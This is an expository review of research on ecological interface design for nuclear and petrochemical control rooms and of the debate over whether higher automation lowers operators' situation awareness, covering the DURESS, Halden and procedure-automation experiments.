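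The same three researchers published two further analyses. In the first, from 1996, the groups took about the same average time to start up the plant, but mimic users were less consistent and occasionally took much longer, even after months of practice. In a plant, an occasional very slow start-up could matter more than a small difference in the average. In the second, from 1998, the balance display seemed to help people understand the process more deeply if they thought about why the plant behaved as it did. People who treated the shapes as patterns to match could end up with shallow knowledge and poor performance.

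### Whether the display helps in normal running

Pawlak and Vicente found that the balance display gave no advantage in normal running, but a 2014 reanalysis found one. It used data from the learning phase of two earlier experiments whose groups had been matched for cognitive style, a person's habitual way of taking in information. Users of the balance display reached their targets significantly faster and controlled the plant more steadily. Adding a third experiment, which differed in whether participants met faults early and whether the sensors were noisy, did not change the overall result.

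Both results could be right if the display mainly speeds up learning. Someone new to DURESS has to discover the link between volume and temperature, and the diagonal makes it visible from the first trial. After a month on the mimic, most people have worked it out. An aviation study fits this explanation. Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (*Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness*, 2017) taught novice pilots to control the flight path and speed of a simulated aircraft. Those with an ecological display did better at first and behaved more consistently, but the two groups' final performance did not differ significantly.

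The display's advantage during faults has a different source. Operators rarely or never see any particular fault, however long they practise, so experience is less able to replace the display.

### The numbers or the shapes

The balance display in the DURESS experiments differed from the mimic in two ways. It added information about flows, heating rates and balances, and it showed that information as shapes. Either difference might explain an advantage over the mimic.

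Vicente and Rasmussen thought engineers should decide what information a display contains by analysing the plant, and that experiments should only decide what form the information takes. That is reasonable for content, because we don't need an experiment to know that an operator can't check a water balance without knowing the flows. But it means that comparing a full display with an incomplete one is a poor test of the graphics, which are the distinctive part of the design.

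In the blocked-valve example, the operator needs to know the flow, and a plain "0" beside the open valve would reveal the blockage about as well as an empty bar. A picture is more useful for the leak, because the operator has to compare two flows and the movement of a level, and a shape shows all three in one place. For a tower like the one at Texas City, though, showing a calculated level in digits might bring much of the benefit and cost far less than redrawing the screens.

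Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, compared two displays for a simulated pasteurizer, a process that heats liquids to kill germs. One was an ecological display and the other was a mimic that showed the measured data as digits. Averaged over the study's conditions, neither display was better for diagnosis or control. The DURESS experiments gave stronger support for ecological displays, perhaps because the mimic's users had the measured data in Reising's study. The plant, graphics and instruments also differed, so the comparison can't show whether that was the reason. Reising also concluded that designers should analyse operators' tasks as well as the plant.

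Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr (2020), in *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets*, addressed the closely related possibility that the ecological display does better because it draws on more instruments. Giving both displays the same instruments makes the test of the whole design fairer. A test of the shapes alone would also have to give both groups the same calculated balances, as graphics for one and text for the other.

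### When the sensors are missing or wrong

A balance display needs more instruments than a mimic. DURESS can supply an exact value for every flow because it is a computer program. In a real plant, each flow needs a meter, and companies often leave out meters that automatic control doesn't need. The display then has to calculate the missing values from the readings of instruments elsewhere.

Calculating flows from valve settings can hide the fault the display is meant to reveal. Suppose a pipe with a single meter splits between two tanks, and the valve to each tank is set half open. The meter reads 4 kilograms a second, so the software shows 2 going to each tank. One valve then sticks at a quarter open. If the flow divides in proportion to the openings and the total stays the same, one tank gets 2.7 and the other 1.3, but the display still draws two equal bars. It would be showing the command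 sent to the valve as if it were a measurement, as the relief valve lamp did at Three Mile Island.

Reising tested this objection with an ecological display whose higher-level values came from either dedicated or distant sensors. The extra information helped participants diagnose faults when it came from dedicated sensors. When it came from distant sensors, participants still detected faults and reasoned about them better than with the mimic, but their final diagnoses were less accurate. Sensor failures did not harm steady-state control with either display, perhaps because such control requires little diagnosis.

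Reising and Sanderson (2004), in *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis with an Ecological Interface*, reached a similar conclusion. The ecological display led to the best diagnosis on average when the plant had a full set of instruments, and was compromised only when the plant had the minimum set. Depending on the price of flow meters, an engineer could see this as a reason to buy more sensors or not to buy the display. Either way, engineers should consider the choice of display when deciding where to put instruments. Balance graphics added to an old plant with few flow meters may look more informative than they are.

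In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some DURESS III sensors. Users of the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every noise level.

This is reassuring about noise, which makes a reading jump around its true value. An operator can average the reading by eye, and the balance line will flicker but point the right way. The transmitter at Texas City instead gave smooth, believable readings that were wrong. Good performance with noisy sensors therefore isn't evidence that people would cope with misleading ones.

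The balance display has an advantage over a mimic when one sensor misleads and the other instruments are right, because the false reading visibly breaks the expected relation among the graphics. At Texas City, a display of this kind would have shown a wide inflow bar, a narrow outflow bar and a line leaning steeply towards "filling", beside a slowly falling level reading. The DURESS experiments did not test whether people who had relied on the same gauge for years would believe the graphic over it.

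### What the reviews conclude

Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed the experimental results of ecological interface design in *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*. They found the approach "remarkably successful" at improving performance in what they call law-driven work, such as process control, where physical laws limit what can happen. Researchers had mostly ignored intent-driven work, such as searching for information, where people's purposes set the limits. Few studies had tried sounds or other non-visual displays.

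Bennett and Flach have long advocated the method, and their literature search was targeted, not exhaustive. The conclusion about process control still fits the DURESS results on faults, but it fits Reising's averages less well. Counting successes also makes it easy to overlook whether numbers alone would have been enough.

McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of ecological interface design published since 1992 and found that designers had used the framework in different ways. One "ecological" display may therefore work for different reasons than another. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, which looks back over 25 years of the approach, describes usability concerns and misconceptions that arose partly from its authors' own projects.

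*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) surveys the method's use beyond process control, in displays for drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers. Aircraft obey physical laws just as heated water does, but controllers' work also depends partly on what pilots intend to do.

### Students and a two-tank plant

Most of the evidence from DURESS comes from students, but Vicente and Rasmussen intended their displays for experienced, rigorously trained operators who used the same interface every day. The six-month study gave its participants the daily practice, but not the training or responsibility of professional operators. Professionals may gain less from the display because they already keep track of the water balance in their heads, or they may know enough physics to get more out of it than the students who learned only its patterns.

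Size is the more serious difference. All five levels of DURESS fit on one screen, but in a large plant a balance graphic may be on a page that nobody has open. The participants also didn't have to run two other units at the same time, as the board operator at Texas City did. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that the simulation lacked the full complexity of real work, but they cited one encouraging precedent, an overview display that Leo Beltracchi had designed for nuclear plants. He based it on the Rankine cycle, the sequence of boiling, expansion and condensation that turns heat into power. A plant had installed the display, and the operators liked it.

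Operators' approval is weak evidence, since people can like a display that doesn't improve their work. Stronger evidence requires testing licensed crews on faults in a simulator of a complete plant, as researchers later did with ecological displays for reactors.

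## Licensed reactor operators test three kinds of display at Halden

Researchers at Halden, a Norwegian town with a laboratory for studying control rooms, compared an ecological display with two kinds of mimic. They tested six licensed crews from a working nuclear plant in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) report in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* that the ecological display helped operators who were watching for a problem that no procedure covered, before any alarm had sounded. In the rest of the operators' work, the three displays did about equally well.

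### The plant and the displays

In a boiling water reactor, the steam that drives the turbine comes straight from the reactor. Seawater then cools the steam back to water in a condenser, and pumps return the water to the reactor. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, who looked after the turbine, condenser and pumps. The researchers built ecological displays only for the turbine operator's side of the plant, so the results come from six turbine operators, one per crew.

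The traditional display put the plant's original wall panels on screens, so the operators already knew its layout. The advanced display kept the mimic diagrams but added small trend graphs and some configural graphics where process experts thought they would help. The ecological display followed the method that Vicente and Rasmussen had demonstrated on DURESS. It covered only part of the plant, so its users had to open traditional pages for the rest. The alarm displays were the same for everyone.

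Lau and Jamieson (2006), in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, describe how they designed one part of the ecological display. The top level of their abstraction hierarchy was the condenser's purpose, to condense steam efficiently with as little pollution as possible. The levels below it were the conservation of mass and energy, then processes such as pumping seawater, then the pumps and valves. The conservation laws took the longest to analyze, because the analyst had no background in nuclear plants and had to learn and check the physics. They left two waste-gas treatment systems out of the final display because the simulator did not model them well enough.

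### Six scenarios, each in two phases

Each crew spent three days at the laboratory. They trained for six hours on the first day. On the second, they had an hour's refresher and then worked through three scenarios, followed by three more on the third day.

Three of the six scenarios involved familiar tasks and equipment failures that the plant's owners had anticipated, and crews could resolve them by following plant procedures. The other three involved unfamiliar events that no procedure could resolve. Each crew used each display twice, once in each kind of scenario, and the researchers varied which display went with which scenario so that no display always came with the easiest one.

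Every scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes, in which the crew monitored the plant before any alarm. The researchers then froze the simulator briefly for a questionnaire. The first alarm sounded within a minute of the restart, and the crew spent the next 30 to 40 minutes, called the mitigation phase, dealing with the event. The crews had instructions to keep the plant safe and at its original power.

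### Scoring the operators

Before the experiment, process experts worked out the best response to each scenario and broke it into items worth up to three points each. During the session, an expert watched what the operators did and said, and awarded the points. An operator's score was the average over the items. For example, an operator who noticed a drifting pressure early (3 points), checked the right pump (2), adjusted a valve late (1) and forgot to tell a colleague (0) would score 1.5.

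This method gives credit for noticing and reasoning, which the plant's final state might not reveal. But an operator could lose points for an equally good solution that the experts had not listed. The expert could also see which display the crew was using. Lau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that different raters give similar scores, but raters who share an expectation about the new displays would also give similar scores.

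Lau and colleagues adjusted the scores for workload to separate problem-solving from the effect of having too much to do. They measured workload by asking operators five questions about how difficult each phase had been. One question asked about ambiguous displays and missing information, problems that a better display should reduce. Operators reported lower workload with the advanced and ecological displays than with the traditional one, so the adjustment probably removed some of the benefit of both. The paper gives only the adjusted results.

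Other members of the team analysed situation awareness separately. Kwok (2007) names the three measures in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory uses questions about how particular readings have changed, and the Halden Open Probe Elicitation uses open questions about what is happening. Self-rated bias measures how accurately operators judge their own awareness.

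### The results

Lau and colleagues tested whether the display affected the scores by itself, and whether its effect depended on the kind of scenario or the phase. The F statistic in the table compares the variation associated with each effect to the leftover variation.

| Effect tested | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Display alone | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Display, depending on the kind of scenario | 1.97 | 0.19 |
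| Display, depending on the phase | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Display, depending on both | 6.08 | 0.02 |

Averaged across all conditions, the displays did not differ detectably. The effect of the display depended on the combination of scenario and phase (last row), and this interaction accounted for 12 per cent of the total variation in the scores. When Lau and colleagues plotted the averages, the ecological display stood out in the detection phase of the unanticipated events, and the differences elsewhere looked negligible. They judged this from the graph and did not report a separate test of that condition.

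The researchers had instead expected the ecological display to do better overall, and especially in unanticipated events, regardless of phase. The second row of the table tests the prediction about unanticipated events most directly, and the effect there was not significant. The advantage before the alarm fits the theory behind the method, but the researchers had not singled out that phase in advance, so the result is less convincing than a confirmed prediction.

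The awareness results followed a similar pattern. Kwok found that operators had moderate to good awareness with the ecological display, about the same as with the traditional one, although the ecological display was new to them. A further analysis, led by Catherine Burns of Waterloo, found that awareness was better with the ecological display in events where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in events where they could. According to Anokhin (2017), Burns and her colleagues concluded that ecological displays could be very effective when combined with traditional displays and with displays that follow the operator's tasks.

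The two findings are compatible, because a benefit in one kind of event can disappear in an overall comparison. But the awareness and performance scores came from the same crews in the same sessions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If one crew happened to be alert in one scenario, both scores would rise.

### What six crews can show

The Halden experiment had six turbine operators, the same as the number of participants in the six-month DURESS study, but each operator used all three displays, so differences in skill between operators mattered much less. If the displays were equally good, the chance that the ecological one would rank first for all six operators is (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. The corresponding chance for the DURESS study was 1 in 20.

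However, if we compared just the ecological and traditional displays, and the ecological one did better for five operators and worse for one, the result would not be strong evidence. Six coin tosses give five or more heads about 11 per cent of the time.

The main finding also rests on little monitoring time. Each of the six operators met only one unanticipated event with each display, and the detection phase lasted at most ten minutes, so the total was between half an hour and an hour per display. Each display was paired with any given unanticipated event about twice. An experiment this small could hardly distinguish a general benefit of the ecological display from an especially good fit with one event.

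Six operators are also too few to show that the displays were equally good in the other conditions. In a simple paired comparison of two displays, six operators give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference across operators. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The newer displays might plausibly have worsened procedural work at first, since the crews had seven hours of training and had known the traditional layout for far longer.

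The researchers were also testing displays they had designed themselves, using a method that several of them advocated, so a replication by another group would be more valuable than a few extra crews would have been.

### Why the benefit appeared only before the alarm

Procedures alone can't explain why the ecological display did no better in anticipated events, because operators had little reason to open a procedure before the first alarm in either kind of scenario. Lau and colleagues argue that designers of conventional displays choose what to show by asking what operators need in foreseen events. The mimic therefore already shows the readings that reveal such an event, and training has taught operators to look at them. The extra information on the ecological display is most useful in events that nobody foresaw.

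An operator following a procedure often has to find one value and check it against a limit. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, modelled how long such checks take in a simulated digital control room, using data from students and operators. Their model predicts the time partly from the number of items on the screen, how similar their names are and how far the cursor has to travel. Its predictions were wrong by 3.17 seconds on average, and their correlation with the actual times was 0.66. Xiao and colleagues did not compare kinds of display, but their approach suggests that adding balance graphics to a page would slow these checks by giving operators more items to search through.

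The theory does not as easily explain why the ecological display gave no benefit after the alarm in unanticipated events. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators may by then have been carrying out a plan, which takes less reasoning than forming one. Another explanation they offer is that the ecological display had the same controls as the traditional one, so it gave operators no new way of acting on the plant. A third possibility is that the alarms removed the advantage, because everyone had the same alarm list and operators with the mimic could have caught up once it pointed to the trouble.

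Among the accidents that motivated better displays, the Halden results are more relevant to Texas City than to Three Mile Island. The Three Mile Island crew's long misdiagnosis came after the first alarms, and the results do not show that an ecological display would have helped at that stage. At Texas City, crews treated the high-level alarm as routine, so the board operator was in effect monitoring for an event without any warning of it.

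### Jamieson's petrochemical study

In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) had professional operators monitor, diagnose and respond to several kinds of event on an industrial simulator. Some used the plant's existing displays. Others used an ecological display that Jamieson had based only on an analysis of the plant, as Vicente and Rasmussen recommended. The rest used a second ecological display, which also drew on an analysis of the operators' tasks.

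Operators with either ecological display finished the trials faster and made fewer control actions than those with the existing displays, but only those with the second ecological display also diagnosed faults better and earned better performance scores. The original method did worse on diagnosis here than in the DURESS experiments. Professional operators have established ways of working, and they may not use all the extra information in a display that does not fit them. The study supports Reising's view that designers should analyse tasks as well as the plant, and it gives some support to Halden's recommendation to combine ecological and task-based displays.

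Jamieson's operators benefited over whole trials, including the response, while the Halden operators benefited only before the alarm. The Halden study could not test the combined display because none of its displays had task-based support of the kind Jamieson added. Neither study separates the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of drawing it as shapes. Halden's advanced display used some shapes, but it still differed from the ecological display in both the information it showed and how it drew that information.

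### Tests in newer control rooms

*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, by Anokhin and Ivkin, describes another trial, which lasted four months at the Leningrad nuclear plant in Russia. It tested an ecological display for the tanks that separate steam from water in that plant's type of reactor. Six licensed operators used the display on the plant's full-scope simulator in four exercises and three realistic scenarios. A later robotics paper, *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, reports that a nuclear ecological display by Anokhin's group reduced errors, reaction times and the load on operators.

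Much of the more recent work is on overview displays, large screens that show the state of the whole plant. Braseth and Fernandes (2024) describe them as a remedy for the "keyhole" effect, in which an operator at a workstation sees only a small part of the plant. A balance graphic on a large screen would stay visible whatever page the operator had open.

Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, tested this kind of display on 25 licensed operators at Halden. The operators answered up to 30 quick questions about the state of a simulated plant, such as the total flow of auxiliary feedwater. Each operator used the workstation screens alone, the overview alone, and both together. The overview matched the workstations' design in the first study, which had 12 operators, and was made of eight tiles with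 a different colour code in the second, which had 13.

The three conditions did not differ significantly in either study. Accuracy was 90 per cent in the first study and 86 per cent in the second, and average answer times were 9 and 15 seconds. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the mismatched design slowed people down, and warn that adding an inconsistent overview may harm performance.

A simpler explanation for the slower answers is that some operators in the second study came from boiling water reactors, whereas all those in the first came from pressurized water reactors, the type that the simulator reproduced. The operators from boiling water reactors took about 20 seconds per question, while their colleagues took about 10, close to the 9 seconds in the first study. The different reactor background therefore accounts for most of the gap.

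The test also left out much of what an overview is for. The researchers had already opened every page the operators needed, so nobody had to search for one. The questions mostly tested whether operators could read a value (level 1 of situation awareness), while an overview is supposed to help them understand how the values relate to each other.

### Why the industry has been slow to adopt ecological displays

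Lau and Jamieson expected in 2006 that a shortage of realistic studies would hold back ecological displays in a conservative, heavily regulated industry. After the experiment, in *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (2008), Lau and colleagues still gave this shortage as the obstacle and called their own study a first step. Such studies take a lot of operators' time. This one took six crews of two for three days each, or 36 operator-days, and produced one short observation per operator of each display in the condition that mattered most.

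Evidence from operating plants is even scarcer. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) points out that most research on how interfaces cause errors comes from laboratories, simulators or qualitative analysis, so it can't show how often such errors happen in real plants. A company can't collect that evidence about ecological displays until a plant installs them.

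The design work also takes time. The analysis of the condenser systems took about three person-months, plus ten days of an expert's time. The turbine and feedwater systems were separate projects, and if each took as long, the turbine side alone needed about nine person-months of analysis. The reactor side and any new flow meters would add to that.

The benefit is also hard to sell, because it would come in events that nobody has thought to include in a test. Based on the Halden evidence, a company that tests a new control room mainly on events covered by its procedures should expect to see no improvement.

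The petrochemical industry has fewer regulatory constraints but has not moved much faster. For *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*, Schwartz, Ikuma and Harvey (2015) visited control rooms and found that operators had to combine the data themselves in every system reviewed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, however, IFE, the institute that runs the Halden laboratory, has sold its own related large-screen design to petroleum companies, but in nuclear work has used it only for research simulators and the research reactor at Halden.

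New reactor designs may increase the pressure to change. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, expect operators to have few physical cues and to depend entirely on how clearly the displays present the plant's condition. Halden researchers have begun to study what happens when displays fail. A draft programme, IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025), lists a simulator experiment in which operators lose their overview displays.

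## The dispute over whether automation lowers reactor operators' awareness

Researchers connected with Halden are also at the centre of a dispute about automation. Many human factors specialists believe that the more of a job a machine does, the less the person supervising it knows about what is going on, and the worse that person copes when the machine fails. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto, who worked on the Halden display experiment, and Gyrd Skraaning of IFE looked for this effect in professional reactor operators and did not find it. Their critics say the effect was not properly tested for.

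### Bainbridge's ironies

The belief that automation lowers operators' awareness goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge argued that designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much as possible still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Most of these tasks are hard. The operator has to monitor the automatic system, notice when it goes wrong, and then either call someone more experienced or take over.

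Operators need manual control skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is making the plant fluctuate. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

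The operator also has to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than just a list of readings. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has had no time to do this.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, no person can check those decisions as they happen.

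Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank receives 2 kilograms of water a second and supplies the same amount, and its feed valve can pass at most 3. A leak starts and grows steadily, reaching 1 kilogram a second after 100 minutes. The level controller keeps opening the feed valve to match, so the level stays on target for the whole 100 minutes while three tonnes of water leak out. By then the valve is fully open, and as the leak keeps growing, the level starts to fall. An operator who takes over at that point faces a large leak and cannot increase the feed to offset it.

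Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The plant should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

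Bainbridge inferred most of this from what was known about skill and memory, and did not measure how much worse operators become. Laboratory experiments later tried to measure it.

### Out of the loop

The difficulty of taking over from automation is now usually called the out-of-the-loop problem. In a much-cited experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, the students had to make the decisions themselves, and those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

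Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of lower awareness was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who watch a program choose a route only have to look at the information instead of working with it. Their experiment seemed to favour intermediate automation, in which the machine helps and the person stays involved.

The students had no other task to draw their attention away. But they were not trained navigators, and a slow decision would not have caused an accident.

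### The lumberjack hypothesis and its numbers

The general claim is known as the lumberjack hypothesis, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. According to the hypothesis, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because the person has lost situation awareness.

Degree of automation depends on which stage of the work the machine takes over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, or carrying it out) and how much of that stage it does. A program that offers an operator three options has a lower degree of automation than one that picks an option and acts unless the operator objects.

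Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors tested the hypothesis in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties,

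τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Three conditions form three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two of them and falls in the third, τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. A τ of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The team averaged τ across the experiments.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | One-sided p |
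|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |

The evidence that automation helps in routine work is solid, but the evidence for its two harms is weaker. The p-values for both harms came from one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double those p-values, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Of the eleven experiments on awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no relation and two found that it rose. The evidence that automation made people feel less busy is also weaker than it looked, because the published p-value for workload was 0.056, but the twelve correlations in the published table give 0.11.

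The most influential finding came from six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, crossing what the team called a critical boundary. The average τ for performance after a failure in these experiments was −0.90. The practical advice is to use automation to help people understand the situation but keep them involved in deciding what to do.

That figure rests on very little data. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured manual performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same Berlin group, which included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary may well be real, since choosing an action makes a person think about the situation in a way that reading a diagnosis does not. But two experiments from one laboratory can't establish it for control rooms.

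Rankings also can't tell a designer whether automation is worth having. If an aid saves b minutes each time it works, costs c extra minutes when it fails, and fails with probability p, the average saving per use is

(1 − p)b − pc,

which is positive when p is less than b ÷ (b + c). An aid that saves one minute and costs 99 breaks even at one failure in a hundred. The meta-analysis shows that b and c both tend to grow with the degree of automation, but not how fast either one grows.

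Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and another used Air Force novices. Only three used experts, none of whom were process operators. In one of the three, air traffic controllers worked with an imperfect conflict probe, and the degree of automation had no detectable relation to any outcome.

### Eight crews and a stuck relief valve

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such results would carry over to a control room. In a reply to another researcher, they argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that adding up laboratory findings can't predict how complex systems will behave. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they attributed their change of mind to four studies "on the road to disillusionment". Halden had been running experiments on automation since at least 1997.

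Jamieson and Skraaning published their main evidence two years later, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested the hypothesis with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight crews of three each completed four scenarios using a computerized procedure system, which guides operators through a procedure and can carry out some of it. In one condition the crew did the work by hand, and in the other three the system did progressively more of it.

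Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew, or the procedure system, opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves that these valves control had closed. One relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The operators were supposed to shut a block valve in the same line, the remedy that the crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to find. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then brought the relief system into use. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty valve again.

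The degree of automation did not significantly affect the crews' response times or performance. Situation awareness improved as automation increased (p = 0.01), and the trend accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in the awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

When asked about being out of the loop, however, the operators gave worse ratings as automation increased, as the hypothesis predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning put little weight on these ratings because performance did not decline. The ratings could also reflect unfamiliarity with a new system or a general dislike of automation.

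### "No proper test"

The proponents, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed a study with professionals but gave five reasons for rejecting its conclusion.

Their most important objection is that the hypothesis is about what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in the simulator a relief valve stuck while the procedure system worked as designed. It would not be surprising if the system helped people deal with a faulty valve, or at least did them no harm. A test of the hypothesis would have required the procedure system to disappear, suggest a wrong step or fail to report the stuck valve.

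Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators rated how important each of eight plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the operators' ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew at Three Mile Island would presumably have rated the relief valve's position as very important while wrongly believing the valve was shut.

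The critics' remaining objections were that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' ratings too readily, had not measured routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off, and had studied too few crews. The same calculation used for the six operators in the Halden display experiment supports the last objection, since it shows that a study of eight crews could reliably detect a harmful effect of automation only if the effect was about 1.2 standard deviations or larger.

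In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. They added equivalent data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments, and calculated that this would raise the statistical power to 94 per cent. The effects of automation on response time and performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This is the best answer to the objection about sample size, although statistical power depends on the effect size the researchers assume.

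They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had been much less strict about measuring awareness, counting some errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as evidence of lost awareness. The complaint is fair, and it weakens the claim that lost awareness causes poor recovery. If a mistake after a failure counts as evidence of low awareness, low measured awareness and poor recovery will tend to occur together whatever the cause.

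Endsley renewed the argument in 2024, objecting that the awareness questions came at the end, after operators had worked out what was going on, and that a crew who had met one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next three. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that crews varied widely in whether and when they found the block valve, even in later scenarios, and that the fault kept recurring while crews dealt with other problems. Skraaning and Jamieson had designed the questionnaire to avoid interrupting the crews' work. Their reply answers the objection about surprise better than the one about timing, because a recurring fault gives operators several chances to learn which readings matter before anyone asks them.

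### What the two sides disagree about

The two bodies of evidence differ in so many ways that they don't contradict each other directly.

| | Meta-analysis | Jamieson and Skraaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly students | Professional reactor operators |
| Task | Mostly simplified laboratory tasks | Full-scope plant simulator |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the system that the automation was testing |
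| Awareness | Questions about the situation, self-ratings, some errors | Ratings of which readings mattered |
| Routine performance | Measured in 16 of 18 experiments | Not measured |

Endsley disagreed with the objection that the wrong thing had failed. She thought the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures because, from the operators' point of view, the procedure system had stopped and left them with the problem. But this means the experiment tested how crews cope when automation reaches its limit and visibly stops, which is easier to catch than automation that carries on while wrong.

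Researchers have tested the second kind of failure with computerized procedures that show a green checkmark when the plant meets a step's condition. The system sometimes left out a correct checkmark and sometimes showed a false one. Non-licensed operators at a training centre noticed the missing checkmarks but not the false ones. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's rules of conduct required and as they had been trained to do.

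This suggests that expertise matters, and that the habit of checking may be the important part of it. But a crew that confirms each step the computer takes adds to the shift supervisor's workload and may lose much of the time the automation was meant to save. Bainbridge cited an early experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

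Other nuclear evidence conflicts with Jamieson and Skraaning's findings. In Tao's experiments comparing paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, the more automated versions improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload but lowered their situation awareness. So a nuclear setting alone doesn't prevent the loss of awareness, and differences in how the researchers measured awareness might explain the opposite results.

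The two sides also disagree about what would refute the hypothesis. Endsley regards it as a statement about probabilities, so she thinks a few experiments that don't find the effect prove little. She also cites 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and classes 58 per cent of them as involving operators who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. These cases show that the problem affects professionals outside the laboratory, but not that it becomes more likely as automation increases, because the list leaves out flights on which the same automation worked or the crew recovered.

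Skraaning and Jamieson read the model as predicting that more automation will generally have these effects. They argue that if the effects depend on the task, the display and the training, the model's proponents should write those conditions into it. That seems a reasonable demand. But a null result from eight crews is a weak reason for a plant manager to stop worrying about what operators would do if the automation failed. Researchers have continued to use the hypothesis, and *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, published in 2025, starts from it.

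### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If the problem is that automation hides information, a display could show it. In the leaking tank, a screen showing the controller's feed valve moving steadily towards fully open would have revealed the leak long before the level changed. Human factors researchers call this transparency, but engineers in other fields use the word to mean hiding a system's workings from its users.

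Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish "seeing into" automation from "seeing through" it. Transparency in the first sense means the operator can see the automation's goals, activities and limits. In the second sense, used in telecommunications and remote control, people don't notice the system working between them and the task. To avoid confusion, Skraaning and colleagues propose calling the first kind "apparency".

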